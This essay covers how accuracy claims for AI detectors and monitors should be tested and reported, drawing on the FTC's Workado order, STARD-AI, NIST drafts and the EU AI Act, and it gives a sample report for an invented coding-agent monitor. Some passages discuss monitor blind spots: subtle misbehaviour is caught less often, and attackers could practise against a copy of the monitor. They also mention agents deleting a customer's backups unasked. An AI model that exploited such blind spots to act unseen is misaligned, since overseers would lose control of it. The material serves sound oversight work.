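
Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use of the detector, and aimed it mainly at marketers, students and other writers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had trained the detector's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado nevertheless advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector had been trained on blog posts and Wikipedia. The company never tested whether that accuracy held for marketing copy.

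The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. They had also published results for other kinds of text. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC conflated these two figures in its own summaries. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) refers to "around 53 percent accuracy", and in the FTC press release an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is a true positive rate (TPR), whereas accuracy on an even mix of human and AI text is the average of the TPR and the specificity. If both figures came from one such test, the specificity was 95.8%, so the detector wrongly flagged about 4% of human texts, while a coin would flag half of them. The coin comparison is fair for a marketer who only wants to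 know whether AI-written copy will be detected, but a student accused of cheating would care more about the false positive rate.

The students, Sivesind and Winje, had been more careful than the advertisements. On the model card for their project, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, they label the results for the academic detectors "in-domain", meaning the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. They report 98.2% accuracy, 96.8% precision and 99.7% recall for the type of model that Workado used.

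A reader can rebuild the four cells from those three numbers. The numbers are consistent with a test of 3,000 abstracts, half of them AI-written, in which the model caught about 1,496 of the AI-written abstracts and wrongly flagged about 49 of the human ones. That is a false positive rate (FPR) of 3.3%, which isn't on the card. If a journal received 1,000 abstracts and AI had written 50 of them, the detector would flag almost all 50, along with about 31 by human authors. Nearly four in ten flags would be wrong, even on the kind of text on which the model performed best.

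### What the FTC order demands

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, the company must have "competent and reliable evidence" for a claim whenever it makes or repeats the claim. The evidence must come from qualified people working objectively, with methods their profession accepts as accurate.

The order sets no minimum accuracy or sample size. In Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. The list of records that Workado must keep is more specific:

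- the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the chosen methods and metrics
- the test data, with its sources and the share of cases in each class
- any processing of the test data, and how it differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training and test data from overlapping
- the reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected use
- the statistical analyses, including confusion matrices (tables of the four cells)

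For five years after it last makes a claim, Workado must also keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on that claim. If this rule had applied earlier, Workado would have had to keep the 74.5% result on file with the 98.3% one.

Customers have no right to see the file, although the FTC can ask for it. According to the analysis of the proposed order, Workado would have had to post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order still mentions a provision whose title describes this duty, but does not contain it. Two advocacy groups, EPIC and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep records sufficient.

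### What the reporting standards require

Medical journals ask authors to publish much of the same information. More than 200 journals have endorsed STARD, the standard 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, according to the review *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity*. Authors must define the test under study and the reference test, and give the timing of both. A flow diagram accounts for the patients at each stage, as *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* explains. The checklist also includes the table of four cells and whether the authors chose the cutoff in advance. The EQUATOR Network, which distributes the checklist, tells authors to publish their completed copy with the paper so that readers can find each item.

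*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the STARD checklist to AI. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires studies to state the intended use of the test and, where it applies, how the test fits into an existing or new workflow. Other additions cover how developers built the model and prepared the data, how people work with the model's output, and whether anyone tested the model on outside data.

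*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of reporting guidelines, criticizes STARD-AI because it is long, may become outdated quickly and gives authors no detailed instructions. The length is less of a problem if the developer puts the main facts on one page and the rest in an appendix.

Guidance on testing AI systems in general is newer and mostly in draft. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026, and appears not to have published a final version by late November. The voluntary guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article from a French-language security site, the draft advises evaluators to record settings such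 as reasoning effort and temperature (how random a model's output is), and to fix a token budget so that no system wins by using more computing power. The draft also suggests putting unique strings into the test data, which later reveal whether a model saw the questions in training.

All three points apply to a monitor that is itself a language model. But AI 800-2 is about evaluating language models and agents, so someone testing a monitor has to add the parts about rare positives, thresholds and reviewers' time. NIST has a separate publication, AI 800-3, on measuring the uncertainty of benchmark results. It also has newer drafts on building custom evaluations, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes, and on measuring how much AI helps its users, the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for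 super intelligence, the US government's current term.)

An international network of government institutes completed its first guide to best practice in AI evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover safeguard testing, agent evaluation or the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with a monitor for coding agents.

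The EU's AI Act requires accuracy reporting only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 15, these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the accuracy. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy figure or requires providers to report counts or confidence intervals. A company's internal monitor for coding agents would probably fall outside the high-risk class.

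### A model report

Together, these standards cover most of what an outside reader needs to judge a claim about an AI monitor, although none was written for that purpose. The table below is a one-page report on the monitor in the running example. The monitor is invented, and so are the version number, exclusions and comparator result.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor flags finished sessions in which the coding agent took a damaging action that the user had not asked for |
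| Monitor | Version 2.3. The archive holds the exact language model, prompt, settings and the code that turns a reply into a flag |
| Information visible | The user's messages, the agent's commands and their output |
| Bad transcripts | 300, each from a different task. A tester inserted one damaging action into each, 240 of them obvious and 60 subtle |
| Harmless transcripts | 3,000, each from a different task, drawn at random from one month's traffic. 75 are hard negatives |
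| Labels | Two annotators who could not see the monitor's output, and a third who settled disagreements. Kappa was 0.69 in a trial on 200 other transcripts |
| Exclusions | 40 of the 3,340 transcripts collected: 28 shared a task with the tuning data, and 12 had no clear label. The monitor flagged 5 of those 12. Counting all 12 as positives gives a TPR of 88.1%, and counting them as negatives gives an FPR of 1.2% |
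| Threshold | Set so that 1% of harmless transcripts from earlier weeks scored above it, and fixed before the test |
| Pass mark | Registered in advance: an observed TPR of at least 80% and an observed FPR of at most 1%. The monitor passed, but the interval for its FPR extends above 1% |
| Comparator | A word-based classifier that read the same text caught 141 of the 300 (47%) at the same FPR |
| Expected precision | 8.3% if one transcript in 1,000 is bad (5.7% to 11.7%), and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is |
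| Confidence scores | Not tested as probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of misbehaviour |
| Cost | About 1,089 reviews a week, which take 180 hours (130 to 250) |
| Interests | The developer paid for the test and the annotators. An outside firm held the test cases |
| Limits | No real incidents, and no agent that tried to hide what it did. A new model, prompt or threshold, or a new version of the agent, requires a new test |

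The results go in a second table, with the counts for each group.

| Cases | Flagged | Not flagged | Share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All bad transcripts | 270 | 30 | 90.0% | 86.1% to 92.9% |
| Obvious | 234 | 6 | 97.5% | 94.7% to 98.8% |
| Subtle | 36 | 24 | 60.0% | 47.4% to 71.4% |
| All harmless transcripts | 30 | 2,970 | 1.0% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Ordinary | 15 | 2,910 | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
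| Hard negatives | 15 | 60 | 20.0% | 12.5% to 30.4% |

With these counts, a reader can disagree with the developer without repeating the test. Someone who thinks the whole interval should meet the pass mark can see that the monitor fails on false alarms. A security firm can see that the monitor might flag a fifth or more of its harmless sessions if most of them resemble the hard negatives.

The entry on the monitor has to include the code as well as the prompt, because Cooney and colleagues found that an error in the code that sets a threshold can change the TPR a lot. If the developer wanted people to read the confidence scores as probabilities, the entry on those scores would also need a reliability diagram with the number of cases in each group, and separate results for the positives.

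### Three weak claims, rewritten

"The monitor caught the incident" is a claim about one case, and a better version includes that case's history. For example, "Version 2.3 flagged a session in which the agent deleted a customer's backups. The customer had already reported the deletion, and we had not used the session for tuning. This is the only incident we have tried the monitor on." The last sentence keeps readers from mistaking one catch for a success rate.

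Instead of "AUROC 0.95", a report could say, "We compared each of 300 bad transcripts with each of 3,000 harmless ones, and the bad transcript scored higher in 95% of pairs. We have not yet chosen a threshold or measured error rates." The second sentence is necessary because a monitor with a high AUROC may still catch few bad transcripts at a strict threshold.

A claim of "no false alarms in testing" needs to include the number of harmless cases tested. With 300 independent ones, the developer could write: "The monitor flagged none of 300 harmless transcripts, so its FPR on similar traffic is probably below 1%, or fewer than about 1,000 false alarms a week." With only 20, the upper limit would be 14%, or about 14,000 false alarms a week. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had no false positives on a test of just over 300 prompts. But its other published figures imply that only about 80 of those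 prompts were harmless, so the result is consistent with an FPR of nearly 4%.

### Judging a published test

Medical reviewers assess other people's accuracy studies with a tool called QUADAS-2. It rates the risk of bias in four areas, which are the selection of patients, the test under study, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. For a review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, the reviewers added five questions:

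- Was the test set independent of the training data, patient by patient?
- Did any test cases come from another institution, or from several?
- Were the annotators unable to see the model's output?
- Did the researchers take images consecutively or at random, instead of picking good ones?
- Did they justify the sample size?

A bad answer to the first or third question was enough for them to rate the area it concerned as high risk, because each of those faults biases the accuracy estimate directly. The same priority makes sense for monitors. If the monitor had trained on the test tasks, or the annotators had seen its flags, a larger sample would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

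The test behind Workado's claim would have passed the first question, since the students kept their training data out of it, but it did not apply to marketing copy. QUADAS-2 rates applicability separately from bias for this reason. A buyer should do the same, because a sound test on somebody else's traffic may still be a poor guide to how the tool performs on the buyer's own.

Anthropic's reports on auto mode give readers a fair amount of useful detail. They describe what the classifier reads, give both error rates before and after the second stage, and give separate miss rates for real and synthetic cases. They also state that the 17% miss rate comes from 52 real actions, which is much more useful than the percentage alone because readers can calculate the 95% interval, about 9% to 30%.

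The published rates are less helpful to a customer who wants to know how often auto mode will wrongly interrupt a session, because none of them is calculated by session. A count of harmless sessions with at least one block would answer that question without giving an attacker anything useful. The 52 actions also include too few misses to show which kinds of overstepping the classifier tends to let through.

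### Secrecy and independent testing

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Someone with the monitor's prompt, its threshold and a list of the cases it missed could practise on a copy until nothing they did was flagged. Transcripts often contain customers' code and personal data. Public test cases can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test easier for those models.

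For the last of these reasons, Scale AI held back the data for DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with NIST's AI centre. It still disclosed information about the test's design and results, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%.

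A monitor's developer can decide what to publish in a similar way. It can publish the definition of misbehaviour, the source of the cases, the labelling method and the four counts, which give an attacker little help. Whether to publish results by category is harder to decide, because an attacker who sees a TPR of 60% on subtle misbehaviour learns what kind to attempt. The developer could publish results for broad categories and show the finer ones only to an outside tester. In place of the prompt, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the prompt file and changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the prompt in use is the one that was tested, and outsiders learn nothing about its wording. The developer can illustrate the labelling rules with invented transcripts to avoid exposing a customer.

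The public must still trust the developer's account of the secret part, but confidential testing can greatly reduce that reliance. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that NIST opened a programme in July 2026 to test AI models on data their developers can't see. Some participants submit data sets to learn how leading models perform on them, while others submit models to learn how they compare with others on the same metrics. The programme starts with models that handle images and text, on subjects such as genomics and public safety, so it is not yet a service for monitors. The same arrangement would suit monitors, though, because neither side has to publish its secrets.

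Some developers already give government testers more access than that. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the same NIST centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. The centre was working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data. In October, three US agencies issued voluntary advice that companies training and testing highly capable agents should have independent evaluators assess their monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

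Confidential testing informs the public only if somebody publishes the results. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an article on the news-aggregation site Head Topics, reports that NIST's centre has stopped releasing its findings. If that is right, its tests may still help the companies and the government, but customers can't use them to check a claim. Outside testing also costs money and takes time, and a tester who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

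The FTC's view that good records are enough seems reasonable for a monitor that only suggests which transcripts a person should read first. It is much less convincing for one that lets every unflagged command run with no later check. For that kind of monitor, an outside tester should hold the cases and run the test, and both sides should agree beforehand that the tester will publish the four counts whatever the result. The developer could ask the tester to withhold individual transcripts but should have no veto over the counts, because otherwise outsiders would mostly hear about the tests that went well.
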